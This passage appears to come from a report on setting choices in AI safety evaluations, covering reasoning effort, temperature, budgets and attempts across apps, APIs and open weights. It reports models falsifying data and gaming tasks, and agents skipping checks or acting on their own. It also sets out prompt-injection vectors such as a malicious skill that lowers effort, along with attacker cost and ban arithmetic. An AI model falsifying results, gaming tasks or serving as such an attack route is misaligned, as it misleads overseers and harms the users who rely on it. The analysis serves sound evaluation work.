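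Counts are more useful than percentages because they show how closely a second test should agree. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. If the runs were independent, the true rates are probably about 0.1% to 0.3% for Astra and about 27% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A repeat that found 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol would agree with Apollo's result, but one that found 1% for Astra would not.

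A report should state its scoring rule exactly enough for readers to redo the arithmetic. OpenAI does this for HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, which deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the penalty is about 3.5 points, which lowers its score from 68.2 to the published 64.7.

Software could produce most of this record automatically. The AgentCyberRange software already saves every request to the model, the tokens used and the reason each run ended. If it printed the settings next to each score, nobody would have to copy them into the report by hand.

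## Test settings and the settings users and attackers can choose

A record of a test's settings is useful only if readers can compare them with the settings people use. Who chooses those settings depends on how a person accesses the model. They may use a chat or coding app, an API (the interface through which a developer's software calls a model), an agent that a company has deployed, or an open-weight model on their own computers.

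### Who controls which setting

| Who | Reasoning effort | Temperature | Token budget | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a chat or coding app | user, from a menu | provider | mostly the provider | user, up to the plan's usage limit |
| Developer using an API | developer | developer, if the model accepts one | developer | developer, up to the rate limit |
| Company deploying an agent | company, which may let users choose | company, if the model accepts one | company | company and its users |
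| Person running open weights | that person | that person | that person | that person |

In ChatGPT, the models and reasoning levels users can choose depend on their subscription plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), most paying users have had GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats since October 2026, at reasoning levels from "Instant" to "Extra High". A "Pro" option uses the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Users on the Free and Go plans get the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

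Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can change the effort level at any point in a session. If they have never chosen a level, the model's default applies. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists the default as medium for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, xhigh for Opus 4.7, and high for every other model with effort levels. A model may run at a different level from the one a user requested. For example, Opus 4.6 has no xhigh level, so it runs at high when a user requests xhigh.

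Developers who use an API can set the effort and cap the output of each call, while their scaffold controls when a run ends. If they don't set the effort, they get the API's default, which can differ from the app's. For example, Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high on Anthropic's API but medium in Claude Code. Switching from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 can also lower the effort without the developer noticing.

Companies that deploy an agent can override these defaults. OpenAI's API runs the GPT-5.6 models at medium unless a request specifies another level, but the coding agent Kiro runs them at high. Companies can also limit the effort levels available to their own staff. Anthropic's *Manage model access for your organization* explains how an administrator can set a maximum for each model, for everyone or by role. The maximum applies in Claude's chat apps and in Claude Code, but not yet in Claude in Chrome,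 Anthropic's browser agent. A company that sets a low maximum to save money might make its coding agents easier to hijack, since thinking protected coding agents in several of Anthropic's tests. But those tests compared thinking on and off, so the effect of a lower effort level is uncertain.

People who run open-weight models control all the settings. A model's developer may recommend a temperature, but users can choose another. Users can also make the model stop reasoning early or continue for longer, as Wu and colleagues did.

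### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Many current commercial models don't let customers choose a temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature and top-p out of their requests because some values cause an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* allows a temperature only when reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, so their temperature can't be adjusted. Developers can set a temperature on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna if they turn reasoning off. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also reject "none", so if the same rule applies, their temperature can't be adjusted either.

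A similar restriction existed before GPT-6. Reasoning models generally don't accept a temperature setting, but GPT-5.2 does at its default effort of "none", according to a table developers compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The general restriction may be why *Safety Under Scaffolding* treated GPT-5.2 as a model without a temperature setting.

Testers can easily miss the change if they reach a model through another company. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores any temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5 and returns no error. A tester who requested temperature 0 through OpenRouter would get normal answers and might report a setting the model never used.

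Testers and users of these models get the same temperature unless the provider changes it after the test. Differences in reasoning effort are harder to rule out because providers have changed the default effort.

### Defaults that changed after release

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the best-documented case. On March 4, 2026, the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At high, some users had waited so long for a reply that the program seemed frozen, and results at medium were only slightly worse in Anthropic's tests. Users soon complained that the agent had become less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a menu to make the setting easier to change, but most users stayed at medium. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

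The API did not change during those weeks, so a safety test that used it at high effort would still have matched the setting of API customers who kept the default, but no longer that of most Claude Code users. Two other changes affected Claude Code that spring. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an instruction to write less lowered scores on one of Anthropic's tests by 3%. A tester who recorded only effort, temperature, budget and attempts would have missed both.

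OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's defaults several times. The source for the first change in the table is Devicebase (2025), a website that reproduced OpenAI's announcement, and the source for the others is OpenAI.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| September 17, 2025 | The default thinking time for GPT-5 on the Plus plan goes from "Extended" to "Standard" |
| December 11, 2025 | Free users get GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning unless they select it, and ChatGPT stops switching to reasoning automatically |
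| January 10, 2026 | OpenAI shortens "Standard" and "Light" thinking for GPT-5.2, and shortens "Extended" by mistake |
| February 3, 2026 | OpenAI shortens "Standard" again |
| February 4, 2026 | OpenAI restores "Extended" |

For 25 days, people who selected "Extended" got less reasoning than they had before under the same label. Anyone who repeated a December test in January would have changed the reasoning effort without knowing it. OpenAI periodically adjusts default thinking times based on experiments with users, so this could happen again.

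Defaults can also differ between customers at the same time. In April 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, wrote that the company would test high effort as the default for Claude Code customers on its Team and Enterprise plans.

### Misusing an agent and attacking someone else's

Someone who misuses an agent, for example to break into a company's network, is its user, so they can choose the strongest model they have access to, the highest effort and the largest budget they can afford. They can also try again after each failure. The default settings hardly matter because such a person has good reason to change them, so a test of this risk should use the strongest settings they could get.

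Someone who attacks another person's agent by prompt injection usually controls only the hostile text and the number of attempts. The agent's operator chooses the model, effort and budget, often by leaving the defaults in place. A test of this risk should therefore use the operator's settings and many attempts. Results from a test at maximum effort apply only to the few agents that run at that setting.

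Attackers can sometimes influence the other settings indirectly. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that made the model reason less. In Claude Code, a skill (a file of instructions the agent can load) can set its own effort level, overriding the user's choice. An attacker who persuaded a user to install a malicious skill could therefore lower the effort, unless the user had fixed the level through an environment variable, which takes priority.

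An attacker who reaches many agents at once will also find some with weak settings. Take an invented case in which 10,000 agents read the same hostile web page:

| Effort | Agents | Attack works on | Agents compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Medium (default) | 8,000 | 0.2% | 16 |
| High | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The attack compromises 37 agents, more than half of them from the 10% of agents that run at low effort. A tester who measured the success rate only at high effort would have predicted 10 compromised agents, and one who measured it only at the default would have predicted 20.

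### The argument for testing only at the highest setting

Testers could avoid these complications if a single test at the highest settings covered everything below them. Let *h* be the rate of harm at effort *e*, token budget *b*, temperature *T* and number of attempts *n*. The claim is that, for every combination people can choose,

$$h(e,b,T,n)\le h(e_{\max},b_{\max},T_{\max},n_{\max})$$

The usual argument for testing at maximum settings has three premises: raising any setting increases harm, nobody can go beyond the tested maximum, and the settings don't interact. The last premise is necessary because testers usually vary one setting and hold the others fixed. More effort may raise harm at a large token budget but not at a small one.

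Harm rises with the number of attempts, because the chance of at least one success can't fall as attempts are added. It also rises with the token budget if the test counts the agent's best answer. Dangerous capability generally rises with effort too, except near the top of the scale. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 made most of its capability gains by high effort, and gains above that level were uneven. Anthropic also warns that models are prone to overthinking at max effort. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5 sometimes scores worse at max. Testers who want to measure a model's maximum capability should therefore try the top few effort levels and keep the best result.

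This premise is often wrong for misbehavior and resistance to attack. Two Claude models gamed tasks the most, or tied for the most, with reasoning off, and attacks on Opus 4.8 as a coding agent succeeded more than twice as often without thinking. Low effort may also lead to careless mistakes. Anthropic notes that Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at low effort when it has a long agent prompt. An agent that skips a check before deleting files could do damage it would avoid at higher effort.

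A different risk at high effort is that an agent may act more independently. Hallie explains that effort also affects how many steps Claude takes before it returns to the user. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Claude checked more of its work at higher levels but also made more choices on its own. Which level is more dangerous may therefore depend on whether carelessness or too much initiative is more likely to cause harm.

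The second premise, that nobody can exceed the tested maximum, is also weak. "Max" is only the top of the effort scale. OpenAI's pro mode adds work at any effort level, as does Claude Code's "ultracode" setting, which has Claude plan a larger workflow for each substantial task. Providers also add features after release. On October 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT could have several agents work on parts of a task in parallel, which a test of the earlier version would not have covered. Token budgets and the number of attempts have no natural maximum either. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $168, and a criminal group could pay many times that.

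A test can also use a model that most people can't access, such as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to organizations it has verified. In Claude Code, when a safety filter flags a request to Opus 5.5 for cybersecurity, the older Opus 4.8 handles it instead. The session keeps its effort level, so a user running Opus 5.5 at its default of medium gets Opus 4.8 at medium rather than at its default of high. Tests of both models at their defaults and at max would miss this combination.

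The settings also interact. A developer can raise GPT-6.1 Terra's temperature or its reasoning effort but not both, so a tester would need at least two tests, one at max effort and one at a high temperature without reasoning. Effort also affects whether a model can act within its token budget, because reasoning counts toward the cap on each call's output. If the cap is 8,000 tokens, a model that reasons for 5,000 tokens at medium effort but needs 10,000 at max can act only at medium, so raising the effort would make the agent look safer.

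The argument is therefore most useful for tests of dangerous capability, provided testers try several high effort levels and allow large budgets. It gives little assurance about prompt injection or unprompted misbehavior, because a lower setting may be more harmful in those cases.

### Testing both ends and the default

Testers don't need a separate set of runs for every combination of settings, so covering them all is less expensive than people often claim. Five effort levels, three token budgets, three temperatures and three numbers of attempts make 135 combinations. But smaller budgets and fewer attempts don't need separate runs, and many current models have no adjustable temperature. Those models need only five sets of runs, one per effort level. An open-weight model tested at three temperatures would need 15.

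Testing every effort level is still difficult for rare misbehavior, which may take thousands of runs per level to find. One compromise is to test the lowest level, the default and the highest, which for Opus 5.5 are low, medium and max. This would reveal any large difference between the lowest and highest levels and show whether the default is better or worse than both.

This compromise could miss a peak between the tested levels, like the one OpenAI found for an attack that worked best at a moderate amount of reasoning. A model can also have more than one default. Sonnet 5.5, for example, has to be tested at both medium and high to cover the defaults in Claude Code and the API. Adding low and max leaves out only xhigh, so the compromise saves just a fifth of the runs. Testing the levels next to the default also keeps the result useful if the provider moves the default by one level, as Anthropic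 did in March.

Testers on a small budget could do most of their runs at the default setting and fewer at the lowest and highest settings. With 100 runs at low effort, they would almost certainly see a behavior that occurs in 10% of runs, but they would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one that occurs in 0.1%. The smaller samples would therefore show whether the agent behaves much worse at those settings than at the default, but they would not rule out rare problems.

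### Price, rate limits and account bans

People who misuse an agent have to pay for it, so the most dangerous setting for them to use may not be the strongest one. Suppose an attacker has $100. A run at low effort costs $1 and succeeds 3% of the time, while a run at max costs $20 and succeeds 30% of the time. The attacker can make 100 runs at low or 5 at max. If each failure has a probability *d* of ending the attack, for example because the provider closes the account, the chance of success within *n* runs is

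$$\frac{p\,(1-r^n)}{1-r},\qquad r=(1-p)(1-d)$$

where *p* is the chance that a single run succeeds.

| | 100 runs at low effort | 5 runs at max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Failures have no consequences | 95% | 83% |
| Each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack | 24% | 73% |

Low effort works better for this attacker when failures have no consequences, and max effort works much better when failures are risky. A tester who compared only the success rates of single runs would conclude that max effort is always more dangerous.

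Falling prices make a budget like this go further. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's price list shows the same reduction from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The price of a given level of ability may have fallen by more than 20%, because in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort on coding and office work, and Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher levels. Subscribers can also get more for their money, since OpenAI doubled the agent and coding usage included in two of its Pro plans on October 29, 2026.

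If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who can afford 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After a 20% price cut, the same money buys 125 attempts, which raises the chance to 72%. If the cost of attacks fell 13-fold in a year, the rate Roodman found for other tasks, the same money would buy 1,300 attempts, and at least one would almost certainly succeed. Testers who base the number of attempts on what attackers can afford therefore need to revise it often.

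Cost constrains a prompt-injection attacker much less, because the operator of the targeted agent pays for its runs. The attacker pays only to write and place the hostile text, and perhaps to practice on their own copy of the agent.

Rate limits slow attackers down but don't stop patient ones. Someone limited to 100 attempts a day can make 1,000 in ten days. Different models may also have separate limits. Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 its own limit, while Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 share another, so a customer could practice on an older model without using up requests to the new one.

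Providers can also make later attempts less likely to work. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker flagged after early failures would then have a lower *p*, so a test with independent attempts would overestimate their chance of success. The attacker could open a new account, but this takes time and may not work for models that require verification.

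None of these safeguards applies to people who run open-weight models on their own computers. They have no rate limit and no account that a provider could suspend, and each extra attempt takes only computing time. A test with few attempts or a small token budget may therefore greatly understate what a determined person could do with such a model.
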